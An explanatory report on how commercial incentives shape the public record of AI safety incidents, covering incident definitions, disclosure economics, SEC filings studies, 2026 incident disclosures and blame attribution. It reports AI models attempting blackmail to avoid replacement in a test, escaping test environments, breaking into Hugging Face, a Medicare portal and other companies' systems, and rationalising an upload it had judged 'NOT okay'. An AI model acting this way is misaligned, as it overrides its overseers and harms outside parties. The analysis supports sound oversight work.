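# How Commercial Incentives Shape the Public Record of AI Safety Incidents

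## The public record of AI incidents and who writes it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. For example, scammers use a cloned voice to empty a bank account, or a software agent breaks into a computer. The public learns about incidents from company statements, security firms' reports, court filings, news stories and databases compiled from the news. No authority keeps a complete public register. The European Union and a few American states require companies to report certain serious cases to officials, but most incidents fall below the reporting thresholds and become known only if someone decides to publish them. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, attributes public knowledge of that year's incidents to independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents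 had breached.

Many of those who write the public record of AI incidents stand to gain or lose from what they publish. An AI model developer may lose customers when its product fails in public, while a security vendor, which sells protection against cyberattacks, may gain customers. These interests affect which events enter the record and how they are described.

### Incidents, hazards, test results and allegations

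The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of news reports about AI harm, chose the word "incident" by ruling out alternatives. According to their workshop slides, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), "accident" and "failure" leave out intentional harm, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe an event.

A more exact definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four harms:

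- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including an organisation's money and reputation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a $25.6 million fraud as a case where AI helped the criminals, and that fraud counts as an incident under any definition.

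An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to one of those harms but is not known to have done so. For example, researchers have shown that small alterations to a street sign can make image-recognition software misread it. The AI Incident Database does not list this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

An evaluation finding is behaviour that testers see in a deliberate test of a model rather than in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails saying it would be replaced. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often attempted blackmail by threatening to reveal private information about the engineers, though nobody was harmed because the scenario was fictional.

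A legal allegation is a claim in a lawsuit on which no court has yet ruled. In November 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI developers in San Francisco to halt further model development, citing cyberattacks and other harms. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories, and the software's explanation for this story treats the harms alleged in the complaint as having happened. Human editors at the AI Incident Database follow a stricter rule. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to write "allegedly" while a case is pending and to keep the word after a settlement in which the defendant admits nothing.

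Catalogues define these categories differently. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Atherton and McGregor count them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Under the AIAAIC Repository's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an event is an incident only if it "becomes public", so a failure that a company keeps secret does not count.

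Test results cause more confusion than near misses. Atherton and McGregor exclude model errors that stay inside testing. The OECD's monitor, which covers hazards as well as incidents, has included laboratory results such as those in the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025). According to the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), no real-world harm occurred. Specialists also confuse test results with incidents. Wei and Heim open their paper with a list of "high-profile cases of harm" that includes a demonstration that models are capable of blackmail, alongside an agent that deleted a company's code and the spread of election disinformation.

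The labels matter when people count incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They found twelve entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories about a general pattern, including an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Two of the composites raised the assessed number of harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

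A test that gets out of hand can fit more than one category of incident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and carried out the break-in while seeking the answers to a test of hacking skill. The episode began as an OpenAI evaluation and became a security breach at Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that state law required a report. Mission Local reported that a California official later told legislators the event "did not meet the threshold". According to GovAI, OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

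Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* appears to describe one of those breaches. The OECD's monitor has two entries that both seem to describe all three breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) from July and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) from September. The simplest way to sort such cases is by where the harm fell. Behaviour that stays inside the test is an evaluation finding, but the event is an incident if the system damages somebody outside the test, whatever the testers set out to measure.

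### The authors and what they can see

Nine kinds of author write most of the record.

| Author | What the author can see | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs of its own models in training, testing and use; little of what happens on other people's machines | Customers and investors |
| Deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system to use) | How the system behaved in its own operations; seldom the inside of the model | Its own customers, or taxpayers |
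| Victim | The damage, and sometimes traces of the attack; often not which AI system was involved | No one pays for the account, but the victim may seek compensation, and a victim company has customers to reassure |
| Security vendor | Attacks on the networks of its clients | Buyers of protection |
| Outside tester | Its own experiments, plus whatever records a developer agrees to show | Grants, donations, public funds or fees |
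| Litigant | Its own experience, plus documents that a court makes the other side hand over | Damages or a settlement; for advocacy groups, donors |
| Regulator | Reports that the law requires and evidence that investigators can demand | Taxpayers |
| Journalist | Public statements, interviews, documents and leaks | Subscribers, advertisers or donors |
| Database editor | Mostly published news | Foundations, donors and governments; some contributors work unpaid |

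The developer usually has the fullest view of the model and the most money at stake. Database editors have far less at stake in any one event, and they see little that others have not already published. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single party can observe every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers, partner companies and application makers. Older industries have the same problem. According to Wei and Heim, most reports of aircraft striking wildlife in American aviation come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

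A first-hand account is a report by someone with direct access to the event or to its logs, the automatic record of what a system did. A second-hand account relies on someone else's report. The same author can give both kinds. For example, Hugging Face could report first-hand what the intruder did on its servers, but it depended on OpenAI for what had happened inside OpenAI's test.

An author with direct access to an incident is not necessarily neutral. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself when describing who was responsible. Incident 1054 in the AI Incident Database, about criminals and propagandists who misused Claude in early 2025, rests on a report by Anthropic, which had itself detected the misuse. Further articles retelling that report would lengthen the entry without adding another firsthand source.

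Outside testers also often rely on secondhand information. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws partly on its compilers' own evaluations but mostly on public reporting, so it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to report or catch.

### From event to citation

An AI failure usually goes through seven steps to become a statistic in a speech or policy paper: event, detection, disclosure, description, coverage, cataloguing and citation. An account can stop at any step, and a different party often controls each one.

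Many incidents go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Automatic monitoring catches only some of what goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The party that caused the harm may also be slow to recognise it. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected its intruder and shut it out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's case had prompted a search. Similar incidents then surfaced at other firms, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that these had been either undiscovered or undisclosed until that summer.

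Public disclosure can come months after an incident. In a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) dates the public disclosure to October. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government, and officials had processed none of the applications. For several months, though, outsiders could have learned of it only if Anthropic or the government disclosed it.

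Whoever discloses an incident decides which details to include, so the first description tends to shape later ones. Arnold and Llerena, writing shortly after OpenAI's statement, listed what outsiders still could not tell: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had received, how much time passed between the breach and its detection, and whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Those answers would help show whether the models were unusually capable or the environment was poorly secured. Descriptions can also omit the name of the product. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Meta, but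 nobody reports which tool the scammers used to make it.

Journalists choose a few events out of many, shorten them and write headlines, and database editors then work from those articles. The OECD's monitor relies on this coverage to classify events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a language model labels each article about an event as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and the event takes the most common label. If two articles describe a hazard and one describes an incident, the event is labeled a hazard. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

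News coverage of AI incidents can become the data for later news coverage. Booth's own article, which TIME published in January 2026, cited the AI Incident Database to report that incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The database consists of news coverage, so that growth rate was itself derived from earlier news stories. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media attention to AI, but people who cite the figure seldom include that qualification.

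### Reasons to hide and reasons to advertise

A company whose system has failed can expect questions from customers, investors, regulators and perhaps a court, and it can avoid most of them by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary reporting is unfair to the companies that volunteer information, because they draw more scrutiny than the ones that keep quiet. On this reasoning, we would expect the public record to understate the failures of AI products, most of all those that only the developer saw.

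But a company can also benefit from saying that its model is dangerous. A model that can break into a well-defended network is powerful, and some customers, investors and governments will want it for that reason. Fortune (2026) reported that, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A sceptic can read this as an advertisement, but a company would publish the same thing if the danger were real and its managers were candid, and pausing work presumably costs money.

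The incentive does not show which reading is right, because both readings predict the same announcement. The same caution applies to the other authors in the table. Security vendors profit from alarm, litigants from a finding of harm and news outlets from attention, but each of them may still describe an event accurately. Readers need evidence that does not depend on the interested party's word. Such evidence existed for the break-in at Hugging Face, which had found the intruder on its own servers and published the fact five days before OpenAI took responsibility.

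## Why companies leave incidents out of the record

A company that keeps quiet about its failures may still draw suspicion. Firms usually announce good news, so customers and investors may reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. Economists showed in the 1980s that this reasoning can force companies to disclose what they know, but that it fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a company knows anything, as is common with AI systems.

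### The economics of silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, analysed a seller who knows the quality of a product that buyers cannot judge. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever it reveals. Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay exactly what they expect the product to be worth. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay 50. Any seller above 50 would then gain by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, the silent ones average 25, so sellers between 25 and 50 gain by revealing their quality too. The average drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until every seller except the worst has a reason to reveal its quality.

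If AI developers were in this position, the one with the cleanest safety record would publish it. The next cleanest would follow to avoid being confused with developers that had worse records, and eventually all the records would be public without any law requiring it.

The argument depends on buyers being sure that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. In Dye's model, a firm learns its own quality only with some probability, and a firm that has learned nothing cannot prove that. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or has learned nothing. They pay a price that averages over both possibilities, and a firm with bad news can get that price by staying silent.

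An informed firm stays silent if its quality is below some cutoff, t. At the cutoff the firm is indifferent: disclosure earns it t, and silence earns it whatever buyers expect of a silent firm, so the two must be equal. Uninformed firms make up a share 1 − p of all firms and have an average quality of 50. Informed firms below the cutoff make up a share p × t/100 and have an average quality of t/2. The cutoff therefore satisfies

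t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

and solving for t gives

t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

If firms are informed half the time, they stay silent below about 41, and if they are informed nine times out of ten, they stay silent below about 24. If they are always informed (p = 1), the cutoff falls to zero and they disclose everything, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. A firm can therefore hide a wider range of bad news if outsiders think it monitors its products poorly than if it has a reputation for careful monitoring.

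The same numbers give a rough guide to interpreting a company's silence. At p = 0.5, about 71% of firms say nothing, and about 29% of those are withholding something. At p = 0.9, only about 32% say nothing, but 68% of those are withholding something. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of concealment when a company is known to log and review everything than when it rarely looks for incidents.

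Uncertainty about what a firm knows is only one obstacle to full disclosure. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) lists others from the economic literature, including managers' own incentives, damage to reputation and the harm from revealing commercially useful information. In the example, if a firm loses 10 points by disclosing and p is 0.5, the cutoff rises from about 41 to about 52, so even some firms of above-average quality keep quiet.

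Dye's model treats p as fixed, but an AI company chooses how closely to monitor its systems, and it has less reason to monitor them well if it benefits from seeming ignorant. The model also assumes that outsiders notice when a company discloses nothing, but people who have never heard of a failure may not think to ask about it.

### Written records and lawsuits

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose incidents, and can discourage them from writing incidents down at all. Sean McGregor makes this argument in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), drawing on long experience of asking companies for incident data. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later few of them do.

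McGregor's explanation starts from tort law, under which people sue for injuries and defective products. A plaintiff has to establish a harm, and an incident report describes one, often with an analysis of its cause. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand such documents during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. If an engineer writes a frank memo explaining why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, the memo helps colleagues fix the fault, but a plaintiff can later use it to argue that the company knew about the fault.

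The legal risk has grown. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits awaiting the outcome. The chatbot company Character.AI settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

Companies still need to know what goes wrong, and according to McGregor many collect "incident analogues" such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These contain some of the information in an incident report without describing anything as a harm. McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might well make products safer, but it would do little for the public record, since an engineering requirement describes what a system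 must do in future and need not mention whom it hurt. In Dye's model, the company becomes better informed, but outsiders find it no easier to tell whether it is informed.

McGregor bases this argument on companies' incentives and supports it with conversations with people in the field. McGregor cites no case of a company that declined to record an incident for fear of a lawsuit, though a company with that fear would be unlikely to put its reasons in writing. Litigation can also add to the public record, because the discovery rules that discourage companies from keeping candid records can bring the records they do keep into open court.

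### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade on US markets have less freedom to stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important, in regular filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers over 30,000 filings by more than 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though much of the language was generic.

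Two studies published in late 2026 compared such filings with actual incidents. The larger, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. It compared them with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after the event.

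Language models then sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, fraud or security vulnerabilities. A human coder checked samples and mostly agreed with the models' classifications. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
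|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, proved unreliable or came under attack, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which are damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of that type of risk. No filing mentioned the type of risk involved when, in the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

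Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. A person hurt in a car crash can sue the manufacturer, but usually nobody in particular has a claim when the public becomes worse informed. The pattern of disclosures fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure what incidents cost the companies, so some omitted harms may have been expensive.

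Company size also seems to matter. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, even though many of those incidents were failures of their own systems. A single faulty product may be too small to interest investors in companies that large. Tesla, which depends much more on one kind of AI, had disclosed the risk in advance for 93% of its incidents.

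Disclosure has also improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to have learned from their own failures. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies added these warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Social system harms remained almost entirely absent from disclosures throughout.

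Very few securities filings describe actual events. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. A company that described an incident only on its website would count as not having reported it.

The study matches incidents to filings by type of risk, so a vague warning can count as disclosure. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in January about vulnerabilities in AI agents, and after the attack it reworded the passage without adding anything about that kind of risk. The study counts this incident as covered. When Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 covered incidents, one coder found that the matching passage described the right harm in 89 of them, though only in general terms in 43.

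The choice of categories affects the results. Grouping the 24 types of risk into seven broad domains lowers the share of all incidents with no matching disclosure only from 50% to 42%. For social system harms, the share falls from 98% to 58%, partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to public information. Companies still disclose these harms less often than system failures under the broader grouping, but the 2% figure depends on the narrower categories.

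The sample also leaves out private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones. These incidents often go unmatched because nobody has named the company whose system the perpetrators used.

Chincholikar and Chawla applied a stricter test to a smaller sample. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the twelve months after the incident for disclosure of the event itself. They found it in four cases. In three more they found a resulting lawsuit or investigation but no clear description of the incident. For 278 incidents the filings contained only general language about the same technology or kind of harm, and for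 22 they contained nothing relevant. To check whether the search had missed anything, the researchers read all the filings for 40 of the unreported incidents in full and found no further disclosures.

The few incidents that companies reported tended to involve large losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property website, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones. Severity may matter less than cost in whether companies disclose an incident, but seven disclosed incidents are too few to tell.

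In both studies, companies specifically reported only 1% to 2% of incidents to investors. The studies drew partly on the same source of incidents, and a few large technology companies dominate both samples, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither shows that anyone broke the law, because a company need not report an incident that a reasonable investor would consider unimportant. American law can make it safer for a company to say nothing than to give a vague warning. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but the SEC has obtained settlements from companies, including Facebook, that described a risk as hypothetical after it had happened.

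Any study of this design also cannot include incidents that companies successfully hid, because the databases draw on public sources. The companies were declining to repeat to investors what outsiders already knew, which is different from the concealment in Dye's model.

### What company researchers study

Companies could also use their scientific papers to report how their products behave once people are using them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors.

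About 4% of the company papers dealt with any of these subjects. Eight company papers were about misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Six covered AI's influence on human behaviour or related problems, but none of those six examined addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although lawsuits over such harms had already begun. Company safety research focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

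Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives. Detailed logs of a system in use may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and they consider it economically rational for companies facing litigation risk and competition to be reluctant to share them. Their comparison with universities suggests that incentives explain only some of the gap. Universities had no products to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same subjects. This may also be partly the companies' doing, since academics could seldom get the data, but academics could have studied public products more than they did. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant work, and the data end before the large growth in the use of AI agents in 2026.

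### The disclosures of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents that had happened months earlier. These cases come closer to a direct test of concealment because one can ask when each company learned what it later disclosed.

The best documented case is the breach of an Australian government data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team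 had documented it by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the next day. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 24 September 2026). OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports, adds that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

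In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise involving an outside testing firm, Irregular. The exercise's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, but Irregular had unintentionally left the model with internet access. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, and said it had contacted the affected organisations. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure.

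Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to publish incidents in batches. On 16 September it disclosed six and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). A month later the company added four more and rated two of them "critical". That brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

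Many more cases may not yet be public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report of 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many of these may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is not a count of hidden incidents.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Lag from event to public |
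|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | About 14 weeks |
| Three companies breached in testing (Google) | May | Late July | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Visa applications on a US government website (Anthropic) | May and August | By October | October | About 5 and 2 months |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Months later for the two rated critical in October | In batches up to 16 October | Months for those two |
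| Backlog of episodes (several developers) | Various dates | Under review in late September | Unresolved on 26 September | Still running |

The rows may overlap, since OpenAI's 19 cases may include the Medicare breach.

Companies may have disclosed so much at once because silence had become riskier. Victims, testers and journalists could now expose an incident, and governments were angry about late notice. If that were the main cause, companies should have been publishing incidents they had known about for some time. Alternatively, companies may have only just begun to look, in which case they should have been publishing old incidents they had recently discovered.

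The Medicare dates mostly support the second explanation. About 98 days passed between the breach and the press reports of 24 September. For roughly 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the public learned two weeks after that. Forlini reports that OpenAI also took months to discover the two critical incidents it disclosed in October. Anthropic also found its three breaches late, when it searched old test records.

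Google's delay is harder to explain by ignorance. The company knew from late July but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, while other developers admitted to similar accidents in Irregular's tests. By then outsiders had good reason to suspect that Google's models had done the same, and in Dye's model a company in that position has more to lose by staying silent. Google still waited until a newspaper published the story, so fear of exposure was evidently not enough to make it disclose first.

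The two explanations are connected. OpenAI's retrospective review followed Hugging Face's announcement of the July break-in, and it turned up the Medicare breach. Most plausibly, a victim's disclosure made ignorance embarrassing, so companies searched their records and then found it hard to keep the findings private. OpenAI will also find it harder to plead ignorance next time, because it has said publicly that it reviewed billions of runs.

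There may also have been more incidents to find, because AI agents became more capable and more widely used during 2026. The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June could reflect a real surge or which records the company searched first. It is impossible to tell from the published cases without figures for how many runs took place each month and how many of them OpenAI has reviewed.

This reasoning depends on when each company discovered its incident, and most of those dates come from the companies themselves. A company that had withheld an incident for months would have good reason to say it had only just found it. Google's date has some outside support, since Irregular also says it notified the developers in late July. But Irregular managed the tests that went wrong, so it has its own interest in saying it notified them promptly.

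## How companies describe the incidents they admit

When a company admits an incident, it also has to say what caused it, and there is often more than one true answer. Suppose a tester forgets to cut a model off from the internet, and the model breaks into a stranger's server. The company can truthfully attribute the break-in to the tester's mistake or to the model's behavior, because it took both for the break-in to happen.

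The choice affects how much the admission costs. For a developer that sells the model, the likely consequences are roughly these:

| Cause the developer names | What outsiders may conclude | Likely cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The product is unsafe wherever it runs | Lost customers, retraining, perhaps a delayed release |
| The test environment | The company was careless, but its customers are not affected | Embarrassment and the price of better isolation |
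| A contractor | The company supervised a supplier badly | A strained partnership and a share of the blame |
| The user | The product works when people use it properly | Little, unless the user objects publicly |
| An attacker | The company is partly a victim | Questions about its defences |

For a developer, a fault in the model is usually the most expensive kind to admit, because it may affect every customer who uses the model. A deployer, such as a bank that rents a chatbot from the developer, would gladly blame the model. Both also have to choose their words with lawsuits in mind.

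### Excuses, apologies and the nearest human

Timothy Coombs, a scholar of crisis communication, sorted organisations' responses to a crisis into three main groups. An organisation can deny that there is a crisis or that it is responsible, sometimes by blaming somebody else. It can diminish the crisis by arguing that it had no control over the event or that the damage was slight. Or it can rebuild its reputation by apologising and compensating the victims. In the theory he set out in 2007, the best response depends on how far the public already holds the organisation responsible. Denial suits a false rumour, but it makes matters worse if the organisation later turns out to be at fault.

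Coombs expected the public to blame an organisation less for a technical fault than for human error, because human error seems easier to prevent. But companies that sell AI can prefer to attribute an incident to human error, since a careless employee may hurt sales less than a fault in the product.

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called one result of this preference a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying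 by hand, and that they had to take over at the worst moment.

### Who answers for AI harms

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for patterns of blame and response in the AI Incident Database. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on them in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. Since 2023 the database's editors had tried to tag official responses from the companies responsible. The researchers read all the reports on the 48 incidents with this tag.

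Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official responses that a developer or deployer volunteered. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a report on a security robot that collided with a toddler. In all five cases, the company could hardly have denied the event. The responses promised improvement but did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently.

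In other tagged reports, companies were answering questions from journalists or regulators, and they often blamed a third party or the user. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust it to their own practice. That may be true, but it would explain the errors only if the hospital had adjusted the tool badly.

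Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with an identifiable company to blame were no more likely to get a response. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. This comparison is limited because most of the tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, so the figures mainly show which incidents caused a public outcry.

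The researchers offer more tentative evidence that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after the Tay episode harmed users, but when it harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. The person closest to an incident is not always blamed. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist asked why regulators allowed Tesla to offer an unfinished system, rather than blaming the driver. The database relies on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, so none of these patterns shows how companies behave in general.

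### Anthropic's two explanations

The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its old test records are an unusually good case for studying how a company decides which cause to give for an incident, because Anthropic publicly changed its mind about the cause. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, the testing firm also involved in Google's case. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

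Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. According to Anthropic, the models attacked real companies because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic also contrasted its case with OpenAI's, in which models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment.

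Some facts in the same post fitted this verdict poorly and gave careful readers grounds to question it. In all four runs that attacked one company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that uploading a booby-trapped software package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and uploaded the package. Anthropic conceded that this behaviour fell short.

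In its July post, Anthropic was fairly generous to its contractor, Irregular. It wrote that both firms could have checked the connection and the logs, and that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thereby accepted the work of fixing the problem without quite accepting all of the blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's shorter account, *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026), was harsher on Irregular, reporting that the hacks came about because the firm had given the models internet access. In the statement the newspaper printed, Irregular did not dispute this and thanked Anthropic for its transparency. A testing firm that depends on AI developers for work has little reason to contradict one in public.

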